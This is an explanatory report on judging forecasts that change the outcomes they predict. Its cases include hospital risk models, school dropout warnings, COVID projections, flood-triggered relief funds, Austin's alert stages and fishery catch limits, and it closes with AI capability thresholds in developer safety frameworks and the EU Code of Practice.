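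In the new records, 4% of the high-risk patients died, compared with 5% of the others. A model retrained on these records will therefore predict that high-risk patients are slightly safer than the others. If the hospital trusts that prediction and withdraws the extra care, 40 of the next 100 high-risk patients will die.

In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a similar problem in an earlier pneumonia project, where a system trained on hospital records learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors, without any model to guide them, had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers noticed the error because the system produced readable rules, and they worried that a less transparent model might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

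Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) estimated how large these effects could be in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*. Using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston, they simulated doctors acting on a model's warnings, and varied how often the doctors followed the warnings and how well the treatment worked. In each case they set the model to flag 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, and measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it left unflagged.

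A model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. Another such model, built after the hospital had begun using a model for kidney injury, lost 8% to 15%, because use of the kidney model had already changed which patients died. When the two models ran side by side, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. If specificity fell from 70% to 50%, false alarms would rise from 300 to 500 per 1,000 patients who were not in danger.

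No method of updating the models worked in every simulation, and Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record when doctors used a model. The study combined real patient data with simulated treatment effects, so the ranges show what could happen under plausible assumptions, not what has happened in hospitals that use such models.

### A model that harms patients and scores well

The AUC can also rise when a model does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that correctly forecasts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops treating them.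 But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

The following invented numbers show what happens to the AUC.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | |
| Alive after six months, all treated | 60 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Alive after six months, only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

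The model causes 30 additional deaths, and its AUC rises because the deaths occur in the group it forecast would die sooner. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude the launch went well.

The meaning of a change in AUC therefore depends on whom the model selects for treatment and whom the hospital treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out every combination for a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody.

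| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises, the model is | If the AUC falls, the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| those at high risk | nobody | harmful | beneficial |
| those at high risk | everybody | beneficial | harmful |
| those with a good outlook | nobody | beneficial | harmful |
| those with a good outlook | everybody | harmful | beneficial |

Their simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, at ordinary sizes of treatment effect. The work uses no patient data, only theory and simulation, so it doesn't show how often hospitals have made the mistake. But doctors do use forecasts in this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer helps them avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

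Calibration is more revealing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the historical records and still calibrated after the hospital starts using it, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. The reason is simple. The model gives each kind of patient a fixed forecast, so if the forecasts match outcomes both before and after, the outcomes haven't changed. (A performatively stable model does match the outcomes that follow its use, but if it changed them, it can't also have matched the earlier ones.)

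In the radiotherapy example, the model forecast 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 20% survived, so a calibration check would have revealed the problem that the AUC did not. But the intensive-care model also failed its calibration check, because it forecast that 40% of patients would die and 4% did. A loss of calibration can show that a model has changed care, and the direction of the error suggests whether patients gained or lost, provided that nothing else changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies and general trends often change too. They also note that American and European medical regulators' guidance on AI centres on monitoring predictive performance, which they consider insufficient to protect patients.

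### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that forecast middle-grade pupils' probability of graduating from high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied its forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils whose later results they knew. The state sorted pupils into three categories and recommended that schools start with those at high risk.

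| Category | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | about 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | about 6% | 83% |
| High risk | about 11% | under 70% |

The system clearly separated pupils who went on to graduate from those who didn't, with an AUC of 0.80. But if schools had used the warnings well, a high-risk label should have improved a pupil's chances of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues tested this by comparing pupils on either side of the cutoff between the categories, where a score of about 0.75 got a high-risk label and a score of about 0.76 got a moderate one. These pupils were otherwise much alike, so any jump in graduation rates at the cutoff should come from the label.

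They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. This is the jump at the cutoff that Farina and Perdomo mention. The estimate is so uncertain because only 1,888 of the 215,000 pupils had scores close enough to the cutoff to be included. The estimated gain from a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points, which could also be zero.

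The scores also consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. White pupils with scores of about 0.35 graduated 80% of the time, as did non-White pupils with scores of about 0.6. Successful help for low-scoring pupils would produce this pattern, but most of the error must have come from the model unless the help worked far better for pupils well below the cutoff than for those near it. Perdomo and colleagues call the miscalibration benign because the scores still rank pupils correctly overall, but schools that helped pupils in order from the lowest score up would have reached White pupils before non-White pupils with the same real risk.

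Nobody can tell from the state's records why the warnings had so little effect. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to respond to a score and didn't systematically record what the schools did. The tutoring may have failed, or there may have been very little of it.

Perdomo and colleagues think that forecasting individual pupils' outcomes more accurately would add little. Information about schools and districts alone identified a group that was at least as suitable for help, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that forecasts based on whole schools or districts would also be "much more actionable". Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying these lessons to places that are very different socially and geographically, such as New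 York City.

### Projections of an epidemic

Epidemic projections state their assumptions, which gives researchers another way to score them. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams of modellers what would happen under four scenarios at a time, such as high or low vaccination combined with a more or less infectious variant. It published 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022, with some projections looking a year ahead. Emily Howerton and colleagues scored them in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*.

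They first discarded the weeks after an unforeseen variant had become dominant, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. Such a variant became dominant in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. For each remaining week, they kept the one or two scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest to what happened. That left 31% of all scenario-week combinations.

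Even in these cases, the projections were overconfident. Each came with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the actual figure 95% of the time if the scenario holds. The interval from the Hub's combined projection contained it about 79% of the time, and the typical single model's interval contained it about 40% of the time.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual figure inside the 95% interval, combined projection | 79% | 80% | 78% |
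| Actual figure inside the 95% interval, median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error compared with assuming no change from current levels | 46% lower | 39% lower | 58% lower |
| Error compared with forecasts made four weeks ahead | 48% higher | 41% higher | 104% higher |

The last comparison puts the projections at a disadvantage because the four-week forecasts could use much more recent data. Howerton and colleagues also note a bias in the projections' favor, since they chose the closest scenarios in hindsight and the forecasters had only one attempt. In 43% of their comparisons, the scenarios they had judged most realistic did not score best, so some projections were accurate even though their assumptions were less realistic.

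The projections were weakest when the epidemic was growing, which is when officials most needed them, and correctly identified only 24% of those periods. The method could not test assumptions about restrictions such as closures and masks because there were no suitable data on what people had actually done. Howerton and colleagues also did not assess whether the projections correctly estimated the difference between acting and not acting, which they acknowledge is what matters for a decision about an intervention.

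A British dispute was about that untested part. On 31 October 2020 the government announced a second lockdown for England, and its scientific advisers showed a chart in which one curve reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December if there were no further measures. The lockdown began five days later. Deaths in December stayed far below 4,000 a day, but this doesn't show whether the curve was accurate, because it applied only if there were no further measures.

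Critics found a better test by comparing the curve with deaths before the lockdown. It implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the actual figure was below 300. New regional restrictions had begun in mid-October, but deaths follow infections by about three weeks, so the restrictions can't explain much of the gap. The modellers had also produced lower projections by then, and the UK Statistics Authority criticised the government for not publishing the data and assumptions behind such figures. The lockdown may still have been justified, since hospitals could also have filled under a much lower curve.

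### Conditional forecasts and causal forecasts

An official can compare the forecast for acting with the forecast for not acting, but the comparison estimates the effect of the action only if the forecasts are causal. A causal forecast gives the probability of the event if someone makes the action happen. A conditional forecast gives the probability of the event in cases where the action happens.

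Suppose a hospital group has 200 high-risk wards, where safeguards cut the chance of an outbreak from 60% to 30%, and 200 low-risk wards, where they cut it from 10% to 5%. Managers put safeguards in most of the high-risk wards.

| | Wards with safeguards | Outbreaks | Wards without safeguards | Outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 180 | 54 | 20 | 12 |
| Low risk | 20 | 1 | 180 | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 55 (27.5%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |

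In this example, safeguards halve the risk in every ward, but a forecaster who knows only whether a ward has them should forecast 27.5% if it does and 15% if it doesn't. Both conditional forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A manager who took the difference between them as the effect of the safeguards would wrongly conclude that safeguards nearly double the risk.

The two kinds of forecast agree if the decision to act is unrelated to the other causes of the event, or if the forecaster accounts for every cause that the decision and the event share. Here it is enough to consider high-risk and low-risk wards separately. In politics the shared causes are harder to list. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers forecasting, gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. If they are in opposition, the answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps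 them win.

The earlier forecast of "0.8 without safeguards and 0.1 with them" was causal, since both numbers described the same ward. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* adds that, to stay correct once published, such a forecast must affect the outcome only through the action. If nurses who hear "0.8 without safeguards" start washing their hands more often, 0.8 becomes too high even if the hospital adds no safeguards.

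### Testing AI forecasters on "what if" questions

Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But policy questions are usually causal, and an AI system will answer any number of them. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a commercial forecasting service, directs customers to a separate function when they control the condition.

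Astral Codex Ten describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but still rated the systems below the best humans on conditional questions.

Nobody can observe the real world both with and without an action, so researchers have turned to Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-run civilizations compete. They save a game, change one thing, and run it both with and without the change. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), nine models forecast what would happen after a civilization changed its government or received extra gold. Telling the models about the change improved their forecasts on average. But one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score of 0.360 after the change of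 government, compared with 0.169 on the ordinary version of the questions. That is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 0.5. The paper presents these trials as a demonstration, not a full test.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on games drawn from 475 simulated worlds. It compares each model's forecast of the effect with the actual difference between the two versions of the game. A model scores 1 if it forecasts every effect exactly and 0 if it always forecasts no effect. If a change raises a quantity by 10 and the model forecasts a rise of 25, the error is 1.5 times the effect and the score is −0.5.

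Most of the models forecast the direction of the effect better than chance would, but nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 for its size in the main setting, worse than if they had forecast no change. Their forecasts moved as much after trivial placebo changes as after real ones, so the models were overreacting to the mention of a change. Because of random events in the game, even a perfect forecaster could expect to score only about 0.39. A system with a manual of the game's rules and extra tools reached 0.13, which suggests that part of the weakness comes from missing knowledge. An official who asked such a model about a proposed restriction could probably learn more from the predicted direction of the effect than from its predicted size, though a strategy game is very different from a real epidemic or economy.

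### Ways to recover a score

The most direct fix is to choose at random who receives the action. Suppose the infection-control hospital randomly chose 20 of its next 100 warned wards to go without safeguards. If the risk without safeguards is 0.8, about 16 of the 20 will have outbreaks, which would clearly support the warnings. If the risk is 0.2 or 0.1, about four or two will, and 20 wards are too few to tell those two risks apart. The test would cause about 14 additional outbreaks if the warnings are accurate, which is why hospitals rarely run it. A lender can run a similar test more easily by granting loans to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, since it pays for the defaults itself.

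Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising access to the model instead, so that some doctors see its forecasts and others don't. This is easier to defend, because no doctor has to withhold treatment. It measures whether patients do better when doctors have the model, which a hospital needs to know before buying one, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are right. Perdomo and colleagues cite a trial of this kind in 73 American schools with about 38,000 pupils, in which around half the schools adopted an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or pupils with low grades. The schools had trouble putting the system into practice, so the results are weak evidence of how good the forecasts were.

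Forecasts can be scored more easily on held-out cases, where they don't affect decisions. The hospital group could have its model issue forecasts for wards that don't yet use them, keep the numbers from the staff, and compare them with what happens. The German banks' loans that were still waiting for approval served the same purpose, as did the weeks before the English lockdown. But held-out cases have to resemble the others, and the banks had reasons to treat theirs differently. Once every ward adopts the system, the hospital also has no held-out cases left and can't detect when the model goes out of date.

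Scoring projections only when their assumptions come true, as Howerton and colleagues did, requires no experiment and withholds nothing from anybody. It works for assumptions about things officials don't control, such as a new variant, because these sometimes come true. It works badly for assumptions about what officials will do. If they always act when the projection for doing nothing looks bad, only the reassuring projections for doing nothing can be scored. A rule that fixes the action in advance, such as a hospital-capacity trigger, at least makes clear which response a projection should assume.

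The last fix is to have the model forecast each patient's risk without treatment. Doctors can then act on the forecast without making it wrong, and retraining no longer has to teach the model that the sickest patients are safe. But to build or check such a model, a hospital must know how well the treatment works, ideally from a separate trial, and who received it, which Wisconsin's records don't show.

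When that information exists, it can show that the infection-control team's warnings were good even though only 10 outbreaks followed 100 warnings. If trials showed that safeguards prevent seven eighths of outbreaks, the risk without them must have been about 0.1 ÷ 0.125, or 0.8. But the calculation is sensitive to the trial result. If the trials showed only that safeguards prevent between half and nine tenths of outbreaks, the same record would fit any risk from 0.2 to 1.

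## What do systems with forecast triggers fixed in advance show?

Flood warnings are easier to score than outbreak warnings because handing out water-purification tablets doesn't lower the river. Relief agencies can therefore check their flood forecasts even if they act on every one. Flood relief programs have also set in advance which forecast starts which action and how often they are prepared to be wrong. The designers of COVID-19 restrictions in Austin, Texas, did the same, as do the councils that set catch limits for American fisheries. In those two cases the action affects the outcome being forecast, so the results are harder to interpret.

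### Money released by a forecast

Relief agencies have traditionally raised money after a disaster. The 2011 famine in southern Somalia followed 11 months of urgent warnings, but donors covered only 47% of the international appeal. Within two months of the famine declaration, they had given more than the whole original request. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) proposed a fund that automatically pays for agreed actions when a forecast reaches a preset probability. Agencies now often call this anticipatory action. They used such plans 146 times in 54 countries in 2025 and released almost $120 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

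To choose the trigger, an agency looks at past forecasts and asks what would have happened if it had acted on them.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast reached the trigger | hit (a) | false alarm (b) |
| Forecast stayed below the trigger | miss (c) | correct rejection (d) |

The hit rate, a/(a + c), is the share of floods the trigger catches. The false-alarm ratio, b/(a + b), is the share of actions not followed by a flood. When a British service tested alerts for surface flooding, floods followed 9 of its 36 lowest-level alerts, a false-alarm ratio of 75%. British emergency responders said that if fewer than 70% of alerts were right, they could do little except raise awareness.

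Suppose an action costs C and prevents a loss L, and acting in vain costs a further ΔC, because staff have to return supplies to the warehouse and explain themselves to donors. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues' condition for acting simplifies to

L × a > C × (a + b) + ΔC × b

Dividing by a + b shows that the share of actions followed by a flood must exceed (C + ΔC)/(L + ΔC). If acting in vain costs nothing extra (ΔC = 0), this threshold equals the market trader's C/L.

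For example, suppose C is 10, L is 30 and ΔC is 5, so the required share is 15/35, or 43%. Suppose also that over many years a calibrated forecast gave a 30% chance of flooding 20 times, and 6 floods followed. It gave a 50% chance 10 times, with 5 floods, and a 70% chance 10 times, with 7 floods. Two more floods came after forecasts below 30%.

| Act when the forecast is at least | Actions | Hits | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio | Gain over never acting |
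|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 18 | 90% | 55% | 30 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 40% | 120 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 35% | 30% | 95 |

All three triggers pass the test, since each beats doing nothing. But the agency loses 90 on the 20 occasions when the forecast was 30%, and the total doesn't show this because profits from acting at higher probabilities outweigh the loss. The agency should therefore compare the required 43% with each forecast probability separately, which rules out the 30% trigger.

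The forecast also has to come early enough. *Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) describes a window between the shortest time an agency needs to act and the longest lead time at which it can be confident in the forecast. For some hazards there is no window. An agency can then speed up its work, act on a lower probability or wait for better forecasts.

Thompson and Gibbins surveyed 28 practitioners and interviewed six more people, many of whom recalled how hard it was to explain a trigger that had apparently gone wrong. They think "false alarm" is a misleading term. If a calibrated forecast triggers action at 75%, the event won't happen after about a quarter of the actions, even when the system is working as designed. It takes many activations to distinguish this from a miscalibrated forecast. With a calibrated 75% trigger, there is about a 26% chance that at least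 two of the first four activations will be in vain.

### Setting a trigger in Uganda

*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Uganda Red Cross Society set its first trigger. Its disaster managers chose three actions: distributing water containers, soap and chlorine tablets; digging drainage trenches; and moving food to high ground. They would accept taking these actions in vain about half the time. They dropped evacuation because about a quarter of them would not accept acting in vain at all.

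The team set the lead times by how long each action takes, which is seven days for moving the food and four for each of the others. It also considered how long each action stays useful. Chlorine tablets handed out today still help if the flood comes three weeks later, so the team counted any flood within 30 days as a hit. If the forecast had been for a particular day, a flood three weeks later would have counted as an error.

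Only one river gauge had records, covering 2,014 days of forecasts, and no event occurred on most of those days. The uncertainty range for the forecasts' reliability ran from almost 0 to almost 1, so it was impossible to tell whether events forecast at 50% happened half the time. The researchers resampled the record 10,000 times to see how often the false-alarm ratio would exceed the tolerated limit of one half.

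| Trigger | Chance that more than half of the actions are in vain |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 70% | 18% |

Raising the trigger from 30% to 70% barely reduced the risk, but this result reflects the shortage of floods in the record more than the effect of the trigger. The tolerated level is also uncertain, because people often say "50%" when they aren't sure. The fund made its first payment in November 2015, and flooding was later reported in one of the project areas. According to Ficchì, of the University of Reading, analysts could compare the forecasts for a later version of the plan with gauge readings at 12 points.

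### When the money arrived

On the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, the United Nations World Food Programme used two triggers in 2020. Staff would start preparing if a forecast made ten days ahead gave a more than 50% chance that the river would exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three consecutive days. They would send cash only if a five-day forecast put the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. This partly avoids the conflict between lead time and confidence, because little is lost if staff check recipient lists and no flood follows.

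The river forecast crossed the readiness trigger on 4 July and the payment trigger on 11 July. From 14 July, WFP sent 23,434 households money by mobile phone to cover about two weeks of food spending. Forecasters expected the peak on 17 July, but the last batch of payments went out on 30 July. After the severe flood of 2019, comparable payments arrived 100 days after the peak.

In *The Importance of Being Early*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared these households with others on the same lists who got nothing because they had no active account with the one payment company WFP had hired. Ten to twelve weeks later, life satisfaction was 18.7% higher among the paid households, and their children were 3.8% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before. In a later survey, the paid households were 52% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. Households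 weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, though the researchers found no difference between the groups in how they used phones or digital money.

It also compared cash with no cash, whereas the case for a trigger depends on early cash being better than late cash. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested that by randomly assigning villages in Nepal and Bangladesh to receive the same sum either at about the time of the flood or at least a month after the peak. A few weeks after the flood, households in the early group were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet and were less depressed. The later group caught up once it had its money, but did not overtake the early group.

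In Nepal in 2022, the forecast reached the trigger on 8 October and the river peaked on 9 October, but the first payments, which were meant to be early, went out on 11 October. In Bangladesh in 2024, the cash arrived two days before the peak. Households benefited in both cases, and WFP puts the gain in acceptable diets in Nepal at 8 points. Cash to buy food is still useful two days after a flood peaks, whereas an evacuation would be too late.

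These trials measure the benefit of acting on a correct forecast. Both took place during actual floods, and WFP had chosen the recipients beforehand, so they can't show how often a trigger is wrong or how much money goes to households that aren't flooded. For droughts in southern Africa, *Anticipatory Action* (2025), from the UN's humanitarian office OCHA, estimates a net benefit of 30% over a traditional response, but OCHA coordinates such programmes itself.

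### Two typhoons that didn't reach the trigger

In September 2021 OCHA and its partners agreed a plan for the Philippines under which a UN fund would release up to $7.5 million if a model predicted that a typhoon would severely damage at least 5,000 homes. Three months later Typhoon Rai damaged 1.9 million homes, but the fund released nothing under the plan. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer review of 510's typhoon model and its use in the Philippines* explains that the storm strengthened sharply less than 24 hours before landfall and the forecasts missed the change. Typhoon Goni had done the same in 2020. The reviewers recommended planning for such storms, since they may be routine.

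The Philippine Red Cross had a trigger based on wind speed, but Typhoon Kalmaegi's winds didn't reach it in November 2025. Anticipation Hub's *The Philippine Red Cross acts to protect people* attributes most of the damage to rain, floods and landslides. A better wind forecast wouldn't have helped, because wind was a poor proxy for the harm, as unemployment was for inflation in Britain.

A week later, forecast wind speeds for Typhoon Fung-wong passed 185 km/h three days before landfall, and the UN fund released nearly $6 million within minutes. The United Nations counts 213 deaths after Kalmaegi and 33 after Fung-wong, and an OCHA official argues that far more people would have died without the actions that followed the trigger. The difference between the death tolls is weak evidence for that claim, because the storms were different and the authorities moved more than 1.5 million people out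 of Fung-wong's path, which they could have done without the fund.

### Staged alerts in Austin

In spring 2020, officials in Austin, an area of 2.2 million people, wanted to keep the number of COVID-19 patients within the capacity of intensive care units and to close businesses for as short a time as possible. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule that the researchers designed with the city. The rule had four stages, from blue (masks and distancing recommended) to red (stay at home), and the city would move between them when the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions crossed a threshold.

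Measured hospital admissions triggered each change of stage, and the designers used forecasting beforehand to choose the thresholds. They simulated an epidemic 300 times under each candidate rule, with infections, compliance and chance varying between runs. They assigned a penalty of 1 to each day in the blue stage and multiplied it by ten for each stricter stage, so a red day had a penalty of 1,000. They then chose the thresholds with the lowest average penalty among those that kept ICU patients within 331 beds in at least 95% of runs. These were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red.

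They tested the result on 300 new simulated epidemics, along with alternatives that included the French government's rule and one from the Harvard Global Health Institute.

| Rule | The city goes to red when | Median days in red over a year | Chance of running out of ICU beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | admissions exceed 120 a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Austin, only yellow and red | admissions exceed 90 a day | 65 | 1.7% |
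| Designed for all hospital beds, not ICU beds | admissions exceed 200 a day | 0 | 20.0% |
| France | COVID-19 patients fill 60% of ICU beds | 39 | 38.0% |
| Harvard | new cases exceed 25 a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0.0% |

The French rule did worse than Austin's on both counts. ICU beds fill some time after people catch the virus, so a city that waits for them to fill acts late, needs a longer closure and may still run out of beds. Case counts rise earlier, but they depend on how many people get tested. Austin's rule had an advantage, though, because its designers had tuned it in the same model they used to compare the rules.

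In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of ICU capacity for COVID-19 patients from 331 beds to 200 because of staff shortages and demand from other patients. The designers reran the model and lowered the thresholds for orange and red. Austin moved to red on 23 December, and the number of ICU patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021. If the city had kept the thresholds meant for 331 beds, it would have moved to red later and very probably run out of ICU beds.

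The closure lasted 48 days, compared with a simulated median of 14 and a range of 0 to 16 in 90% of runs. That simulation assumed 331 beds, so the smaller capacity probably explains some of the gap. Yang and colleagues add that, of 22 areas in Texas, Austin's spent the fewest days that winter under state-ordered limits on elective surgery and on how many customers businesses could admit. One winter can't confirm the 95% guarantee, though, because a peak just under the limit could occur with a rule that is safe 95% of the time or with one that is safe 60% of the time.

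Yang and colleagues report 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people in Austin's county by March 2021, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in Houston's county. They had designed the system they were assessing, and they didn't adjust for differences in age or income. The figures are consistent with the alerts having helped, but Austin might have done better than Houston without them. An earlier two-stage version, in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, was fairly robust to errors about future transmission, but not to people relaxing the protection of those at high risk.

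### A margin for error in fishing limits

American fisheries use a margin instead of a switch. Scientists estimate how many fish a stock contains from survey trawls, catch records and the ages of the fish, and from that they calculate the overfishing limit, the largest catch that the stock can sustain. Since 2006 federal law has required annual catch limits, and federal guidelines say that the chance of overfishing should be no more than 50%. A regional council that accepts a smaller chance lowers the limit by a formula:

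catch limit = estimated limit × exp(zσ)

Here σ is the typical size of the error in the estimate, on a logarithmic scale, and z is the point on the standard bell curve with the accepted probability below it. At 50%, z is 0 and the catch limit equals the estimate. At 45%, z is −0.126. With the σ of 0.36 that the Pacific coast council used for its best-studied stocks, zσ is −0.045 and exp(−0.045) is 0.956, so the catch limit is about 4% below the estimate. The table applies the formula to an estimated limit of 10,000 tonnes. Its last column uses the larger σ that the council chose for stocks with poorer data.

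| Accepted chance of overfishing | z | Catch limit if σ = 0.36 | Catch limit if σ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 45% | −0.126 | 9,560 | 9,130 |
| 40% | −0.253 | 9,130 | 8,330 |
| 25% | −0.674 | 7,840 | 6,150 |
| 10% | −1.282 | 6,300 | 3,970 |

At 45%, the margin is small even when the estimate is poor. If boats catch their full limit, the council expects overfishing nearly half the time. That is tolerable only because a year of slight overfishing usually does little lasting harm, and the next assessment can correct it. A margin also avoids a gate's sudden jump. If the estimated limit falls by 1%, the catch limit falls by 1% too, so nobody gains much from nudging the estimate past a particular number.

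The value of 0.36 came from a 2011 study by Stephen Ralston and colleagues, which measured how much the estimates for 17 Pacific stocks changed when scientists reassessed them. Successive assessments varied about twice as much as the uncertainty within a single assessment implied (37% against 18%). A council that relied on each model's own uncertainty estimate would have set the margin at about half the proper size. The Pacific council later raised σ to 0.5 and made it grow with the age of the assessment.

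### Errors that keep going the same way

The formula assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. In some fisheries they are usually too high, and each new year of data tends to lower the model's estimates for earlier years. Scientists call this a retrospective pattern and measure it with Mohn's rho, the average proportion by which the first estimate for a year exceeds the later one.

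Suppose the estimates run 30% too high and σ is 0.36. If the council accepts a 45% chance of overfishing, it sets the catch limit at 0.956 × 1.3, or 1.24 times the typical true limit. The real chance of overfishing is then about 73%. To bring it down to 45%, the council would have to cut the estimated limit by 26% instead of 4%.

A 2008 assessment of cod in the Gulf of Maine put the spawning stock at about 34,000 tonnes and on course to recover, but the next assessment, in 2011, put it at about 12,000 tonnes. In 2013 managers cut the catch limit by more than three quarters. In a 2024 paper, Graham Edgar and colleagues looked for similar overestimates in 230 fisheries around the world by comparing original estimates with later estimates for the same year. For overfished stocks, the original estimates were generally too high, and many reported recoveries disappeared in the later estimates.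 Later assessments are also models and may be wrong, but they have more data, because fish caught in later years reveal how many young fish there were earlier.

New England's scientists often divide the estimate by 1 + rho when the retrospective pattern is strong. Like any correction based on past errors, this works only while the errors stay about the same size. Nobody can be sure they will, because the cause of the pattern is often unknown (unreported catches and a rise in natural deaths can both produce it).

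### Conditions for a trigger that works

Designers need repeated cases to know how large their errors are. The Pacific council had 17 stocks that scientists had assessed repeatedly, and its first σ was still too small. Uganda had thousands of daily forecasts but only a few floods. Austin had one epidemic and simulated the rest, which tests a rule only against its designers' assumptions. AI developers who set safety margins around capability thresholds have few past cases for estimating σ.

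Quick feedback makes up for some of this. Austin's designers learned in October that their capacity figure was wrong and had two months to fix it. The cod assessment was wrong for three years before the next one, and boats fished according to it throughout. The feedback also has to measure the harm itself, so even perfect hourly wind speed readings would not have helped with Kalmaegi.

People must be willing to take the triggered action needlessly some of the time. The tolerated error ranges from half of all actions in Uganda to one simulated epidemic in 20 in Austin, because the consequences of acting needlessly and of failing to act differ from case to case. Uganda's managers would hand out chlorine tablets on an even chance of a flood, but they would not evacuate a village at those odds, so the plan covers only the cheaper actions. A trigger for an expensive action needs a much better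 forecast.

Finally, the people in charge have to revise the rule between emergencies, not during them. If a committee can reconsider the threshold after the forecast has crossed it, the trigger is only advice. Austin came close to changing its thresholds too late. Fearing a loss of public trust, the city waited until admissions were rising to announce its lower thresholds, but it did so before admissions reached the new trigger.

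## How are forecasts of AI capability used in decisions on training and release?

Companies that build advanced AI systems have adopted rules that resemble Austin's stages. Each rule describes a capability threshold, a level of ability that would be dangerous without extra protection, and lists the protection a company needs once one of its models reaches that level. Some companies and regulators call the threshold a risk tier.

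METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has written a set of such rules for developers to adapt. Under the hacking rule in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model crosses the threshold if it can solve, half of the time, offensive cybersecurity problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before training such a model, the developer must protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft by most attackers. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities and watch for criminal use.

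The developer can decide on release by testing the finished model. But it can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, so it can meet the security requirement only by forecasting what the training will produce, early enough to install the security first. A company that waits for the test will find out that it needed better security only after it has trained a model worth stealing.

Even testing a finished model involves some forecasting. A test measures what the model did for a few testers with the tools they had at the time. Users may later find better tools or ways of prompting, and the developer assumes these won't add much capability. METR's template calls for a safety margin to cover such improvements.

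### What the EU asks companies to predict

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that AI companies can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

Each company that signs writes its own framework that defines risk tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. For every risk that has tiers, Measure 1.1 also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must also explain its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

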